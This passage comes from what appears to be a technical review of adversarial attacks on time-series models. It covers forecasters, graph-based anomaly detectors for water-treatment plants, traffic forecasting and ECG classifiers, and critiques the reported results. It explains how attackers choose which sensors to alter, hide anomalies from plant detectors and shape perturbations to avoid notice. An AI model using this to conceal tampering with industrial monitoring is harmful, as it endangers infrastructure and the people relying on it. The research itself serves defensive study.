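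The choice of target is a bigger problem. The target was the true future values plus 10% of their absolute size, and no attacker would know those values at the time of the forecast. The target is also very close to the truth. Normalised values typically have an average size below 1, so a forecast that matched the target exactly would have an average error below about 0.1. PatchTST's average error on ETTh1 without an attack was 0.405, so a completely successful attack would have made the forecast about four times as accurate. Much of the improvement in the table may therefore come from correcting the model's ordinary errors.

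In the untargeted test, PGD raised the average error on ETTh1 to 0.531 and Fre-CW raised it to 0.498, although the paper describes Fre-CW as better. On ETTh2, a second transformer dataset, Fre-CW raised the error more, to 0.552 compared with 0.514 for PGD.

### Conflicting changes to the same reading

All of these attacks treat each window as a separate input, although successive windows share readings.

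Take the series 10, 14, 17, 19, 20 and a forecaster that extends the line through the last two readings. From 10 and 14 it predicts $2 \times 14 - 10 = 18$. The series is levelling off, so every forecast is too high by 1. An untargeted attacker therefore wants to raise each forecast, by raising the second reading in the window and lowering the first. With ε = 0.1, attacking each window separately gives these changes:

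| Window | Forecast | Actual value | Change to first reading | Change to second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14 | 18 | 17 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 14, 17 | 20 | 19 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 17, 19 | 21 | 20 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The error grows from 1 to 1.3 in each window, and the squared error rises by 69%. But the attack changes the reading of 14 to 14.1 in the first window and to 13.9 in the second, and it also assigns conflicting values to the reading of 17. An attacker could not produce this result by tampering with the sensor, and would have to alter the data separately each time the model read them.

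Su and colleagues require a single change per reading, and choose it by adding up the gradients from all the windows that contain the reading:

$$g_t = \sum_{i\,:\,t \in \text{window } i} \nabla_{v_t} L\big(f(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $v_t$ is the reading at time $t$. In the example, the gradient for the reading of 14 is $+4$ in the first window, where it has a weight of 2 in the forecast, and $-2$ in the second, where its weight is $-1$. The sum is $+2$, so the attack raises the reading. It also raises 17 and 19 and lowers 10. The three errors become 1.3, 1.1 and 1.1, and the mean squared error rises by 37%. No consistent set of changes within the bound does better.

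Each step of the method computes one gradient per window and then adds up the entries that belong to the same reading, so it costs about as much as a step of PGD. The full version, MI-TGAM, also uses momentum. (Its printed update multiplies the sign by the reading itself, which would reverse the step for negative readings. The absolute value, as in the definition of the bound, would avoid this.)

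### Results with one change per reading

Su and colleagues tested four forecasters: FreTS, a simple feedforward design; SegRNN, which is recurrent; TimesNet, which is convolutional; and iTransformer. The models used 96 readings to predict the next 96. The attacks could change each reading by up to 10% of its value, and the iterative ones took 10 steps of 1%. The table shows the average rise in mean squared error across the four models:

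| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | PGD | MI-TGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT (transformer temperatures) | 6.1% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.0% | 7.5% | 5.4% | 25.7% |
| Traffic (road occupancy) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 9.5% |

MI-TGAM raised the error most in every case. Its largest effect was on iTransformer with the electricity data, where it raised the error by 55.6%, compared with 5.8% for BIM.

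PGD was weaker than BIM on all three datasets, although the paper introduces it as the stronger attack. The step budget probably explains this. Ten steps of 1% add up to exactly the 10% bound, and in the earlier calculation that budget gave PGD an average change of only 0.75ε. PGD's gain was 0.73 of BIM's on ETT and 0.72 on Electricity, but only 0.61 on Traffic. The paper does not test this explanation, which is inferred from the settings, but running PGD for 20 steps would show whether it is right.

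The comparison with MI-TGAM has a different weakness, which is how the other attacks were adapted. They optimise each window separately and so can propose conflicting changes to the same reading. Su and colleagues picked one of these changes at random for each reading. Away from the ends of the series, a reading appears in 96 windows, so only about one change in 96 in any given window was designed for that window. In the small example, random picking raises the squared error by 25% on average, compared with 37% for summed gradients. Averaging the conflicting changes, or taking their most common sign, would be a stronger baseline.

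A separate test without the constraint shows how much the random choice costs. It covers only TimesNet on the Traffic data:

| Attack | One change per reading | Separate changes in each window | Separate changes, transferred to the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 3.8% | 85.9% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 2.8% | 59.6% | −0.3% |
| MI-TGAM | 15.5% | Not applicable | 0.9% |

MI-TGAM always makes one change per reading, so its transfer figure also comes from consistent changes. Picking among conflicting changes at random removed over 95% of BIM's effect. The requirement of one change per reading explains only part of that loss, because MI-TGAM achieved 15.5% under it, and a better search might achieve more. A robustness test that ignores the overlap can therefore exaggerate the danger several times over, and one that resolves the conflicts carelessly can make a model look almost immune.

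Changes that raised TimesNet's error by 86% barely affected the other three models. With one change per reading, MI-TGAM transferred best on average, raising the error by 6.5% on ETT, 8.0% on electricity and 2.1% on Traffic, compared with at most 4.3%, 4.4% and 0.6% for the other methods. Perhaps a change that has to work in 96 windows is less likely to exploit a quirk of one model.

Summing the gradients seems to matter more than repeating the steps. In a test on ETT with SegRNN, MI-TGAM had nearly its full effect after a single step.

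### Readings that have not arrived

MI-TGAM produces changes that could exist in a recorded series, but an attacker could not compute them in time. The last window containing a given reading ends 95 steps after it, and the model's forecast from that window covers the next 96 steps. The summed gradient therefore uses data from up to 191 steps after the reading. With hourly data, the attacker would need to know almost eight days of future values.

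A real-time attacker has to choose each change when the reading arrives and cannot revise it later. In the small example, the attacker might raise every reading by 0.1, because the newest reading has the largest weight in the current forecast. But that reading becomes the older one in the next window, where its change partly offsets the change to the new reading. Each forecast then rises by only 0.1, and the squared error rises by 21% instead of 37%. The attacker also has to guess whether the forecasts are too high or too low. They are too high in this example, so lowering every reading would reduce the squared error by 19%.

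*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for this setting. The target is a small convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead, and the attacker has full access to it. The attack keeps a rolling buffer of recent data and perturbs the input at fewer than 10% of time steps. To choose them, it computes a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a stated probability, and attacks when the interval is wider than most recent ones. It generates the perturbations with FGSM, BIM or a momentum method.

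The reported error was up to 2.42 times that of an attack that did not select its moments. However, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, when it normally means the model is less certain. They also measure the error only at the attacked steps and do not give the clean error for those steps. The method may therefore pick moments when the forecast would have been poor anyway.

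The effect of ε supports this suspicion. On one household dataset, tripling ε from 0.05 to 0.15 roughly doubled the root-mean-square error under the unselective FGSM attack, from 0.117 to 0.237. Under the selective version, the error rose only from 0.253 to 0.297, so much of it may not come from the perturbation. If the selective attack changes a whole window at a selected step and leaves the next, overlapping window clean, it also still gives the same reading two values.

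Zhang and colleagues found that the most recent readings had the largest gradients in the pretrained models they tested. An attacker who can alter only recent data may therefore be almost as effective against some models as one who can alter the whole input.

### Tests on foundation models

Time-series foundation models are large forecasters that train on many kinds of series and then predict new ones without further training. Zhang and colleagues attacked six of them on eight datasets with PGD and with SimBA, a black-box search that tries preset patterns of change and keeps those that help. The table shows the range across datasets of the error that each attack added, as a multiple of the clean error:

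| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| Chronos | – | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 0.52 to 2.50 |

The bounds on the perturbations were large, although the paper attributes the damage to minimal perturbations. The results are averages over bounds from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input, so for a series with a standard deviation of 1, the largest bound was a full standard deviation. TimesFM was still far more fragile than the other models under the same bounds, despite being among the most accurate on clean data.

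TimeMoE's low figures under PGD are poor evidence of robustness. SimBA, which does not use gradients, did more damage on all eight datasets, and this is a warning sign of gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's gating, which sends each input through only some of its parts, disrupts the gradient. They did not run PGD on Chronos or TabPFN-TS, because these models convert readings into discrete categories. The BPDA method of Athalye and colleagues got around a similar obstacle in image models.

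The same study built targets from the model's own forecast, so its targeted attacks did not need the true future values. A target could halve, double or flip the forecast, add a steady drift, or shift only part of it. Against TimesFM, PGD reduced the forecast's distance to the target by 58% to 80% when the target changed the whole forecast, and by 27% to 47% when it changed only part.

Some attacks on other models moved the forecast away from the attacker's target. With one partial target, PGD left UniTS's forecast about seven times as far from the target as it had been without an attack. The search failed in that case, since leaving the input unchanged would have given a better result. Keeping the best point found, instead of the last one, should prevent such failures.

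Window length had different effects in different studies. Zhang and colleagues report that extending the input from 128 to 512 readings increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold when half the readings could change. Su and colleagues, who tested windows of 48 to 120 readings, found lower errors under attack with longer windows. Their constraint may contribute to this result, because with a longer window each change has to work across more forecasts. Longer inputs can also lower the clean error, which would reduce the error under attack even if the attack added the same amount.

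Some forecasters can only be queried. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, estimated a gradient by adding a small random signal to the input and observing how the forecast changed. They then used the gradient's sign to take one step that pushed the forecast towards random noise, limiting changes to the input to 2% of the dataset's mean. On ETTh1, this attack raised the squared error of a forecaster based on GPT-4 from 0.071 to 0.083, while random noise of the same size raised it to 0.076. The error of TimeGPT, a model trained specifically on time series, rose only from 0.059 to 0.060.

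A defender also lacks the future values, so cannot check a suspicious forecast against the outcome. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the window. The model forecasts the later part from the earlier part, and the detector compares that forecast with readings that have already arrived. The tests used the query attack of Liu and colleagues and a generator of realistic anomalies, but not PGD. Combined with other evidence, the comparison gave an F1 score above 0.91 on every dataset. Detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average, within the 16 milliseconds the paper allows for a local control centre.

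Foundation models also did badly in a benchmark that uses no gradients. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasters on structured faults, such as a shock that arrives late or sensor drift that spreads to other variables. The foundation models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile under these faults. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data became the worst under faults. These faults need not fit inside a small ε-ball, so a model's resistance to PGD would not show how well it withstands them.

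## Sensor networks: an attack on a graph of time series

In a sensor network, every node of a graph produces a time series. An attacker may be able to change a model's output for one sensor by altering the readings of others. Xaviar and Ardakanian designed BETA (budgeted explainability-guided targeted attack) for this setting. It runs PGD on the readings of a few sensors, either to hide an anomaly at a different sensor or to cause a false alarm there.

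### The detectors

Xaviar and Ardakanian tested BETA on two detectors, Graph Deviation Network (GDN) and its extension TopoGDN. *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) introduced GDN, which learns a graph of the relationships between sensors and detects deviations from them. During training, it learns a vector for each sensor and links sensors whose vectors are most similar. An attention layer then combines the recent readings of linked sensors to forecast each sensor's next reading.

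The anomaly score of sensor $i$ at time $t$ is its forecast error on a standardised scale:

$$s_{i,t} = \frac{|x_{i,t} - \hat{x}_{i,t}| - \mathrm{median}_i}{\mathrm{IQR}_i}.$$

The median and the interquartile range (IQR, the width of the middle half of the values) are those of that sensor's errors over time. The detector flags the sensor if the score exceeds a threshold, which was 26.42 for GDN on data from a water-treatment plant.

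Suppose a tank's level sensor has a median error of 0.004 and an IQR of 0.002. If the forecast is 0.51 and the reading is 0.52, the score is 3. An attacker who alters the neighbours' readings so that the forecast drops to 0.46 raises the score to 28. This causes a false alarm, though the tank's own reading is unchanged. If a real anomaly instead produces a reading of 0.58, the score is 33 with the original forecast. Raising the forecast to 0.54 lowers the score to 18 and hides the anomaly.

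*Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) explains that the original GDN uses the highest score of any sensor, so one anomalous sensor is enough to flag the whole time step. Xaviar and Ardakanian leave out this step and judge only the target sensor. BETA can therefore succeed by their measure while still setting off the plant-wide alarm, for example because the altered readings look anomalous.

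*Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection based on Enhancing Graph Attention Networks* (2024) introduced TopoGDN, which adds a summary of the graph's overall shape and filters that cover several lengths of time. BETA assumes a fixed graph, but according to the paper, TopoGDN updates its graph as the window moves.

### How BETA works

BETA has three constraints. It may change at most $B$ sensors, it may move no reading by more than ε, and it may not change the target sensor at all. The last constraint reflects the assumption that operators protect their most critical sensors. The attack has four stages:

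1. The attacker queries the detector and trains a surrogate to reproduce its decisions about the target.
2. GAFExplainer, a tool for explaining the outputs of GNNs, finds the $B - 1$ edges that most influence the surrogate's decision.
3. If those edges join too many sensors, the attack keeps the $B$ with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for nodes whose neighbours also score highly.
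4. PGD raises the surrogate's loss by changing only the chosen sensors.

With a budget of five, GAFExplainer keeps four edges. If the edges are all connected, they join at most five sensors, and if one of those is the target, four are left to attack. Four edges that share no sensors join eight sensors, so the third stage has to remove some of them.

Xaviar and Ardakanian justify the use of centrality with a linear model in which $L$ layers multiply the features by $A^L$. As $L$ grows, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which gives the centrality scores, increasingly determines how changes spread. The argument is weak for GDN because it has only one attention layer. Centrality also does not depend on which sensor is the target, so only GAFExplainer adapts the choice to the target.

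### Results for both detectors

The experiments used three datasets: SWaT, from a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors and actuators; WADI, from a water-distribution testbed with 127; and SJVAir, from 41 air-quality sensors in Fresno, California. The anomalies in SWaT and WADI come from staged attacks on the testbeds. For SJVAir, Xaviar and Ardakanian added bursts of random noise to the data. They scaled all readings to [0, 1], set ε to 0.1 and ran PGD for ten steps of 0.01 from each of five random starts. The main tests allowed changes to five sensors.

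Each cell in the table gives the score without an attack, under a random attack and under BETA. The random attack replaces the readings of five randomly chosen sensors with random values. AUC-PR summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, and target accuracy is the share of correct decisions about the target.

| Detector and data | F1 | AUC-PR | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, SJVAir | 0.979 / 0.365 / 0.279 | 0.825 / 0.724 / 0.439 | 0.857 / 0.749 / 0.303 |
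| GDN, SWaT | 0.852 / 0.574 / 0.376 | 0.914 / 0.874 / 0.506 | 0.836 / 0.726 / 0.433 |
| GDN, WADI | 0.790 / 0.541 / 0.453 | 0.785 / 0.700 / 0.411 | 0.902 / 0.882 / 0.684 |
| TopoGDN, SJVAir | 0.848 / 0.788 / 0.553 | 0.920 / 0.743 / 0.457 | 0.875 / 0.788 / 0.455 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.877 / 0.803 / 0.439 | 0.890 / 0.884 / 0.589 | 0.893 / 0.799 / 0.642 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.905 / 0.803 / 0.556 | 0.919 / 0.834 / 0.615 | 0.985 / 0.965 / 0.739 |

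BETA lowered every score more than the random attack did. F1 fell by an average of 50.45 percentage points for GDN and 36.07 for TopoGDN, though the paper writes these figures as percentages. Relative to the original scores, the average falls are about 57% and 41%.

The size of BETA's advantage over the random attack depends on the measure. For GDN on the air-quality data, the random attack caused 88% of the fall in F1 that BETA caused, but only 26% of the fall in AUC-PR and 19% of the fall in target accuracy.

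The F1 scores are also hard to reconcile with the target accuracies. An F1 of 0.979 means that at most about 4% of decisions are wrong, whatever the share of anomalies, but GDN's target accuracy on the same clean data is only 0.857. The two measures must therefore be computed over different sets of decisions.

Most of the drop in target accuracy probably came from false alarms. Only 6% of the WADI test data is anomalous. If that is also true of the target sensor, hiding every anomaly would lower GDN's accuracy by at most 6 points, but BETA lowered it by 22.

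Even with a budget of one sensor, BETA lowered GDN's target accuracy considerably, to 0.498 on SJVAir, 0.680 on SWaT and 0.878 on WADI. With a budget of six, it lowered accuracy to 0.254, 0.376 and 0.618, respectively.

Xaviar and Ardakanian conclude that protecting the target is "entirely ineffective" if its neighbours are not secure. However, they did not test an attack on the target itself, so their results don't measure how much the protection helps.

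### The choice of sensors mattered more than PGD

Two further tests separate the choice of sensors from the way BETA changes them. Both borrow from Zügner and colleagues' Nettack, here restricted to node features. One runs PGD on the sensors that Nettack selects. The other uses Nettack's method to change the sensors that BETA selects. The table gives target accuracy:

| Detector and data | Nettack | PGD on Nettack's sensors | Nettack's changes to BETA's sensors | BETA |
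|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, SJVAir | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.385 | 0.303 |
| GDN, SWaT | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.443 | 0.433 |
| GDN, WADI | 0.799 | 0.754 | 0.728 | 0.684 |
| TopoGDN, SJVAir | 0.685 | 0.656 | 0.580 | 0.455 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.784 | 0.720 | 0.653 | 0.642 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.796 | 0.739 |

On average, switching to BETA's choice of sensors lowered accuracy by about 15 points and F1 by about 11, while switching to PGD lowered each by about 5.

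Much of the improvement in sensor choice seems to come from GAFExplainer. When Xaviar and Ardakanian chose sensors by centrality alone, GDN's accuracy on SJVAir was 0.446 with three sensors and 0.373 with six. Adding GAFExplainer reduced accuracy to 0.303 and 0.201.

The last figure, 0.201, is hard to reconcile with a separate six-sensor test, in which the same attack on the same detector and data left an accuracy of 0.254. A version that could change every sensor except the target left 0.230. An attacker with access to all those sensors could change just the best six, so a perfect search would never do worse with more sensors. Either the search missed much better perturbations or the results vary considerably between experiments. The gap between 0.201 and 0.254 is about as large as PGD's average advantage, so that advantage is much less certain than the benefit of choosing sensors well.

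PGD may also have had too few steps. Its ten steps of 0.01 add up to exactly ε, and the same tight limit probably weakened PGD in the forecasting tests. More steps might have made PGD look more important.

### Problems with the experiment

The random attack is not limited to BETA's bound. It draws each new value from the feature's full range, so a reading of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 changes by 0.25 on average, which is 2.5 times the bound. BETA did more damage with smaller changes. But no test applied random noise within the bound to the sensors that BETA selected, so it is unclear how much more damage PGD does than random noise of the same size.

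The misplaced mask in BETA's printed update rule (see the section on the infinity norm) could be more serious. If the code followed that rule, it set 46 of the 51 rows in SWaT to zero, including the target's row, and much of the damage would come from deleting data.

The windows also overlap. Each window covers 100 readings and a new one starts every ten, so most readings appear in ten windows. BETA attacks each window separately, so it can assign ten different changes to the same reading, which is the same conflict that arises in forecasting.

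Some of the SWaT changes may also be impossible. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) counts 24 continuous sensors and 27 actuators with whole-number states among the 51 nodes. A pump is either on or off, but BETA's algorithm doesn't rule out a state of 0.1.

Xaviar and Ardakanian also assume, without testing it, that nobody would notice a change of less than 0.1.

### What the attacker needs to know

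The attack is grey-box, meaning that the attacker knows the detector's graph but not its parameters or training data. Xaviar and Ardakanian consider this plausible because operators may disclose the graph, or an attacker could infer it from past data. However, the relevant graph is the one the detector learned, which may differ from a plan of the plant or a graph based on other data.

Training the surrogate requires repeated queries to the detector. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) rules out such queries because they could raise the alarm. Its black-box attacker instead records normal traffic and trains an autoencoder to turn anomalous readings into normal-looking ones.

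BETA also needs the current readings of all the other sensors. Under the threat model, sensors send their data in batches at slightly different times, and the attacker holds back the compromised sensors' batches until the others have arrived. This requires access to every sensor's traffic, including the protected target's. An attacker could read every sensor but change only five, but compromising five devices would not be enough to gain that access.

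The algorithm also takes the target's true label as input. An attacker who is physically tampering with the plant knows there is an anomaly, but one who only alters data may not.

Erba and colleagues had already limited the number of sensors an attacker could change in attacks on detectors for water networks. On recorded WADI data, changing four of 82 sensors reduced a detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. Their attack could set a reading to any value in the sensor's normal operating range, so no ε limited the size of the change.

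### Traffic forecasting

Road sensors also form a graph of time series, but attacks on them usually aim to make a forecast less accurate. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) attacks models that forecast traffic speeds in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The attack could change the readings of 10% of the sensors, about 32 of the 325 in the Bay Area.

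The attack uses the model's own forecast in place of the unknown future speeds, and adds a little random noise to avoid a zero gradient at the start. It ranks the sensors by gradient size, then takes five steps of 0.1 on the selected ones. It starts from an estimate of the current readings, so it is closer to BIM than to PGD with a random start.

The bound was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so if speeds ran from 0 to 70 mph, a reading could change by up to 35 mph. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe this limit as imperceptible to people. The selected sensors can also change over time, so the attacker may need access to many more than 10% of the network's sensors.

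The table gives the average absolute error for four models on the Bay Area data. The random and PageRank attacks use ordinary PGD. PageRank ranks sensors by their position in the road graph.

| Model | No attack | Random sensors | PageRank | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 4.99 | 4.86 | 6.13 |
| STGCN | 2.83 | 5.79 | 9.61 | 9.34 |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
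| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.47 | 4.80 | 14.96 |

The attack tripled Graph WaveNet's error. Liu and colleagues call this a degradation of 67.8%, because they divide the increase by the error under attack instead of by the original error.

Choosing sensors by gradient mattered much less for Graph WaveNet than the choice of sensors did for BETA. With random sensors, the full attack still produced an error of 5.90. The choice may have mattered far more for MTGNN, but the attacks in the table also differ in other ways, so its effect can't be isolated.

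Adversarial training reduced Graph WaveNet's error under an attack on random sensors from 6.15 to 2.47 and raised its error on clean data only from 2.03 to 2.09. However, the defence tests did not include the attack that selects sensors by gradient, which was the strongest against the undefended model.

*Ants* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks traffic models by altering the graph's edges but not the sensor readings. Liu and colleagues keep the edges fixed because many models learn the graph as part of their parameters.

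### Attacks on a single road

Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, objects to both the bound and the network-wide average. An attacker who controls a sensor can report any speed the hardware permits, and so has no reason to stay within ε of the true speed. The attacker is also more likely to want a false jam on one road than a worse average for the whole city.

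In one test, an attack with ε = 0.5 on five linked Bay Area sensors raised Graph WaveNet's error at those sensors from 1.9 to 6.1 mph. If the forecasts for the other 320 sensors stayed the same, the average error across the network would rise by less than 0.07 mph.

Zhang's main attack drops the infinity-norm bound and steers the forecast towards a traffic jam. Penalties discourage large total changes, disagreement with neighbouring sensors and abrupt changes in the trend. The trend penalty for three successive readings is $|x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}|$. It is 0 for speeds of 60, 55 and 50 mph, and 10 for speeds of 60, 60 and 50 mph.

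In one case, the attack lowered the reported speeds from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, and the forecast fell to 31 mph. A model trained on this attack forecast 53.9 mph, still below the true speed of 68.1 mph.

Adversarial training against infinity-norm attacks gave little protection overall. In five of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the error was higher than with no defence. But the training reduced the error of the model STTN from 40.2 to 20.4 on the Bay Area data, and from 36.9 to 13.6 on a dataset of traffic counts.

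Zhang also reports that node choice "matters least" among the factors tested. This seems to contradict the results for BETA, but Zhang's tests changed and scored the same five sensors. An attacker who controls the target sensor can change its forecast directly, whereas BETA has to work through other sensors, few of which may have much influence on the target.

As a defence, Zhang trains a detector to find readings that disagree with nearby sensors or change unnaturally, and gives its output to the forecaster. In 13 of the 15 combinations, this reduced the error more than adversarial training on the same attack. In one combination, an attacker who also tried to avoid detection raised the error only from 11.9 to 13.6 mph.

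The main comparison used 40 attack steps. As the number of steps increased from 10 to 80 in a separate test, the defended model's error rose from 5.1 to 23.8, so the 40-step results may understate how much the attack can increase the error.

### Recorded data and running plants

Nearly all of this evidence comes from recorded data. SWaT and WADI are physical testbeds, but BETA's experiments altered stored readings from them. The traffic studies also altered stored readings, taken from public datasets. The speed data that Liu and colleagues used date from 2012 and 2017.

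Descriptions of this research can blur the difference between using a running testbed and using recorded data. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues state in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) that they used an operational SWaT testbed, but their adversarial samples came from its December 2015 dataset. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes earlier work by Zizzo and colleagues on SWaT, in which changing an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors could hide real attacks from an LSTM detector. This kind of attack assumes that the attacker can rewrite the values field devices report.

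Erba and colleagues came closer to a real attack by connecting a detector to the running WADI testbed and manipulating the testbed's actuators in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes each. The detector flagged four of the five manipulations without concealment and none with it. The faster of the two concealment methods took about 5 milliseconds per time step, well within the ten seconds between the testbed's readings.

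This test shows that the computation is fast enough for live use, but not that BETA would work in a plant. Erba and colleagues simulated the changes to the sensor values, placed no limit on the number of sensors and did not use PGD. The satellite test from the section on anomaly detectors used a deployed system, but that attack changed the monitored readings directly.

Recorded data also leave out the plant's response to an attack. Mustafa and colleagues describe an attack that raises a tank's reported level while the real level stays the same, so the controller keeps pumping until the tank is empty. In a running plant, the flow and pressure readings would then change, which could expose the attack or make the damage worse. In a recording, the readings that the attacker does not alter stay the same.

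## Does a small bound make a change hard to notice?

Papers often describe a perturbation as stealthy or imperceptible. This can mean that the change is small in some norm, that people looking at the data don't see it, or that screening software doesn't flag it. An infinity-norm bound guarantees only that the change is small. Researchers often assume that the other two follow. Xaviar and Ardakanian, for example, assumed that nobody would notice a change of less than 0.1.

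These four perturbations of a series of 100 readings all have an infinity norm of 0.1. Total variation is the sum of the absolute changes from each reading to the next. The last column is the mean square of $\delta_{t-1} - 2\delta_t + \delta_{t+1}$, which is large in magnitude where the perturbation bends sharply.

| Perturbation | Euclidean length | Mean | Total variation | Mean squared bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
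| Constant shift of 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating +0.1 and −0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 19.8 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of ten readings at +0.1, then ten at −0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.007 |
| Smooth wave with a cycle of 20 readings | 0.71 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.00005 |

On a plot of a flat series, a change that alternates in sign appears as a zigzag. A constant shift moves the whole line, so it can't be seen without the original for comparison. A monitor that tracks the average would detect the shift but not the zigzag. One that tracks the differences between consecutive readings would detect the zigzag, but it would register the shift only when it begins.

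Software can also find changes that people cannot see. Suppose the readings have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, twice the size of the perturbation. The constant shift and the alternating change would both be hard to spot by eye. But the average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.02, so the constant shift of 0.1 moves it by five standard errors. The alternating change moves the difference between the odd-numbered and even-numbered averages by 0.2, which is also five standard errors, since that difference has a standard error of 0.04.

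### Why sign steps leave blocks and spikes

Because a sign step ignores the size of the gradient, it makes abrupt changes to a series. Suppose the gradients for nine successive readings are

$$(0.8,\ 0.5,\ 0.2,\ -0.3,\ -0.6,\ -0.2,\ 0.4,\ -0.01,\ 0.5).$$

With ε = 0.1, FGSM raises the first three readings by 0.1 and lowers the next three by 0.1, so the perturbation starts as two flat blocks with a jump of 0.2 between them. It then raises the seventh reading, lowers the eighth and raises the ninth. The eighth gradient is almost zero, but FGSM uses only its sign, so the eighth reading still drops by the full 0.1 and creates a spike. A step proportional to the gradient would have changed the readings gradually and left the eighth nearly untouched.

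The pattern persists when the attack takes repeated steps. A reading whose gradient keeps its sign moves until it reaches the bound, and clipping holds it there, so neighbouring readings often end up shifted by the same amount, +ε or −ε. In *Time series adversarial attacks*, Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attribute the sawtooth shapes that BIM leaves between −ε and +ε to this clipping.

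The same pattern is less obvious in an image, where it changes the brightness of many pixels. A line plot has far fewer values and shows each one as a height. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference by changing one pixel of a photograph and one reading of a heartbeat series by 37.72% each. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the altered reading is immediately visible.

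### Smoother perturbations

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) are a natural test case because doctors read them by eye. Han and colleagues studied attacks on ECG classifiers in a 2020 paper first released as *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019). Their example of an ordinary attack contained visible square waves. To avoid these, they replaced each entry of the perturbation with an average of itself and its neighbours, weighted by a bell curve. The attack smooths the perturbation before computing the gradient, so it searches for a perturbation that still works once smoothed.

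For example, a simple average of five readings turns a jump from −0.1 to 0.1 into a ramp through −0.06, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, and reduces an alternating change of ±0.1 to ±0.02. The smoothed perturbation stays in the ε-ball because averaging cannot push an entry past the bound, but the attacker can no longer reach most of the ball's corners.

The restriction did not protect the ECG classifier. The review *Deep Learning for Detecting and Locating Myocardial Infarction by Electrocardiogram* reports that a highly accurate model misclassified a normal heart rhythm as atrial fibrillation with high certainty. Han and colleagues also added random noise to their adversarial examples and smoothed it in the same way, and the model still misclassified the new signals. Smooth adversarial examples therefore seem to fill whole regions of the input space.

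Later ECG studies still use this method. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) uses it alongside PGD, averaging over 5 to 19 readings, and reports that it removes "unrealistic square wave artifacts". *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) also runs PGD on a compressed representation of the signal, which a decoder turns back into an ECG. The argument is that the decoder produces only plausible traces. However, a bound on the compressed representation does not directly limit how much any reading changes.

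Pialla and colleagues took a different approach, which they first published as *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks* (2022). Their attack minimises

$$-\mu\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\|\delta\|_2 + \lambda\sum_i |\delta_i - \delta_{i+1}|,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the class probabilities change. The last term is the total variation of the perturbation. It heavily penalises the alternating change in the table, but it charges the blocks slightly less than the smooth wave, 1.8 against 2.0. This penalty therefore discourages frequent reversals more than sharp edges.

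On the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, the smooth attack succeeded about as often as BIM with ε = 0.1 and usually produced a shorter perturbation. On almost every dataset, it succeeded less often than the same attack without the smoothness term. Pialla and colleagues suggest that spikes and sawtooth shapes help to fool a classifier, so an attack without them is less effective. They report that both people and neural networks find the smooth changes harder to detect, but they support the claim about people with example plots and did not test it with observers.

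### High or low frequencies?

Other researchers have tried to hide perturbations by making them less smooth. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that slow changes, such as a shift in level, are easier to see than fast oscillations. Their method, SFAttack, perturbs the stretch of the series that best separates the classes, called a shapelet, about ten times as strongly as the rest. It then removes the slow components of the perturbation, which are those that take more than eight readings to complete a cycle.

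SFAttack and the smoothing methods both aim to remove square waves, but they remove different parts of them. About four-fifths of the energy of the block-shaped change in the table is in a slow wave that repeats every 20 readings, and the rest is in faster waves that form the edges. Smoothing removes most of the faster waves, while SFAttack removes the slow wave and leaves bursts of oscillation at the edges.

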